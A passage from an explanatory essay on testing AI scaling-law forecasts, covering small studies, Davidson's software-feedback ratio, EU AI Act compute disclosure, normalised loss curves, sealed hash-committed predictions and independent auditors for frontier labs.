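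Most of the studies were also small. Among the papers that report how many data points they used to fit each law, the number ranges from four to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no agreement on how many orders of magnitude a law can safely be extrapolated. Some researchers estimate losses between measured points and then fit the curve to the estimates. This can smooth away a bend, and readers need the original runs to tell whether it has.

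The survey's checklist has four parts: the equation, the training of the models, the collection of results, and the fitting. It covers most of what the tables above require about runs and methods, including the range of model sizes, the choice of settings, the starting values of the fit, and a check of the finished law. But the checklist is meant to make a fit reproducible, and a researcher could complete the short version without naming a rival curve, a location for the next break, or an end date.

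Registration is rarer, but Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University in 2025, starts each experiment with a public page that states the hypothesis and the plan, then shows the results during the run. Ruan's team published the curves it would use to predict later models. OpenAI recorded its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended but released them only afterwards, so outsiders have to trust the company about the dates. A project that already announces its large runs could add a rival forecast with no break and a rule for breaks with almost no extra work.

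Several people have asked companies for particular figures. Raschka wants OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, and METR's analysis of those losses also discusses which further data would help. Davidson asks companies to train their newest methods with the previous year's compute and publish the result. The purpose is to find out whether progress would speed up once AI systems did all the research. Many models of that situation depend on

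r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

If r is above 1, software improvements feed further improvements and the slope keeps rising, even with a fixed stock of chips. If r is below 1, progress fades. Methods that work better at larger scale inflate r when compute is growing, because part of the measured gain comes from the extra compute. In Davidson's invented example, the gain is 3.3-fold at the new scale and 2.5-fold at the old one, which is 24% smaller on a logarithmic scale. An r of 1.2 measured the usual way would therefore be 0.91 with compute held fixed, which reverses the forecast. Davidson guesses that the real correction is small because companies probably measure efficiency every few months, before compute has grown much, but only they can confirm this.

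Publishing compute alone would be simpler. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies could publish each model's training compute immediately because they already know it, whereas other promised disclosures, such as public reports of security incidents, need new systems. A METR staff member quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase prefers loss to compute as a basis for limits, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from better compute efficiency. Compute figures would be valuable, but forecasters also need loss, because the slope they forecast is the change in loss with compute.

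Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes current figures for the company and proposes three public measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The research and compute measures could help forecasters tell whether AI help or reinforcement learning caused the company's acceleration, especially if Anthropic reports them often enough to show which changed before the slope did.

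The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires some disclosure, but mostly to regulators. Developers of general-purpose models must record the number of parameters, the training time and the training compute, and give these records to the EU's AI Office on request. The public gets only a summary of the training content. Developers must also notify the European Commission when a model passes 10^25 FLOP. That total includes all compute used to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data, so a shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning may not be visible in it. The Act doesn't require companies to publish losses or the smaller runs behind a scaling law. Regulators could use the records to check a claim about compute, but outsiders could not use them to score a forecast.

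### Secrecy and partial remedies

Companies have two main reasons to withhold these data, competition and safety. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but judged that shared safety measures were worth it. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because, it said, the details could accelerate other developers. This is also a safety argument. If faster progress is dangerous, releasing information that speeds up every company matters even to people who don't care about Anthropic's profits.

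Developers have a reasonable case for keeping their training recipes secret, but a weak one for withholding losses and compute totals. Tuned settings, data mixtures and descriptions of new methods are close to a recipe, and a competitor could copy them within weeks. Losses and compute totals show how well the recipe worked, but not what it was. Rivals could learn from a sudden steepening of the slope that there is a method worth looking for, but they can often infer that from the finished model, and outsiders already estimate the compute of many models from public information.

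Normalised curves would hide a company's absolute position and keep most of what a slope forecast needs. Suppose a developer divides every loss by the loss L₀ of one reference model, and every compute total by that model's compute C₀. The scaling law becomes

L/L₀ = E/L₀ + (A·C₀^(-α)/L₀)·(C/C₀)^(-α)

Dividing loss and compute by the reference model's values doesn't change the exponent α. On log-log axes, it only shifts the curve, so every bend keeps its shape and its distance from the reference model. The worked example, divided by its starting loss of 3.00, becomes 0.567 + 0.433·x^(-0.15). A forecaster could predict a break at 100 times the reference compute and check the prediction without knowing the reference model's original loss or compute.

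Only the shape of Anthropic's loss curve can be compared with OpenAI's. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Don't Worry About the Vase considers the limited comparison acceptable at first, because the relative path of one company's models matters most. Both published curves plot loss against date. If the companies added relative compute, readers could use the curves to test the scaling law, but they could also see how fast each company's training runs had grown.

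Sealed predictions protect the forecast instead of the data. The developer writes the forecast in a file, adds a long random number, and runs the file through a cryptographic hash function to produce a short fingerprint, which it publishes with the date. When the developer later releases the file, anyone can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the file hasn't changed. The random number stops competitors from finding the forecast by hashing every plausible one. If OpenAI had done this in 2022, readers could have checked when it predicted GPT-4's loss without relying on its account.

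A seal cannot stop a company from making many forecasts and opening only the successful ones. If each of 20 independent sealed forecasts has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. The company therefore has to number its forecasts and promise to open all of them by a fixed date. A seal also does not show whether the company measured the outcome honestly.

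Outside auditors can check a forecast's outcome without making the runs public. Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its internal risk teams have. Such an evaluator could hold the sealed forecast, confirm which runs existed on the cut-off date, and apply the agreed scoring rule to the larger run.

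The public result could then state only that the forecast beat the no-break rival, that it lost, or that the test was inconclusive. This would reveal far less than a loss curve, but readers would have to rely on the auditor to check for other explanations of the break, such as a changed test set or poor tuning. The auditor's checks should therefore be public even if their inputs are not. If the company can redact the verdict, it should have to agree before the run that the auditor may disclose any redaction.
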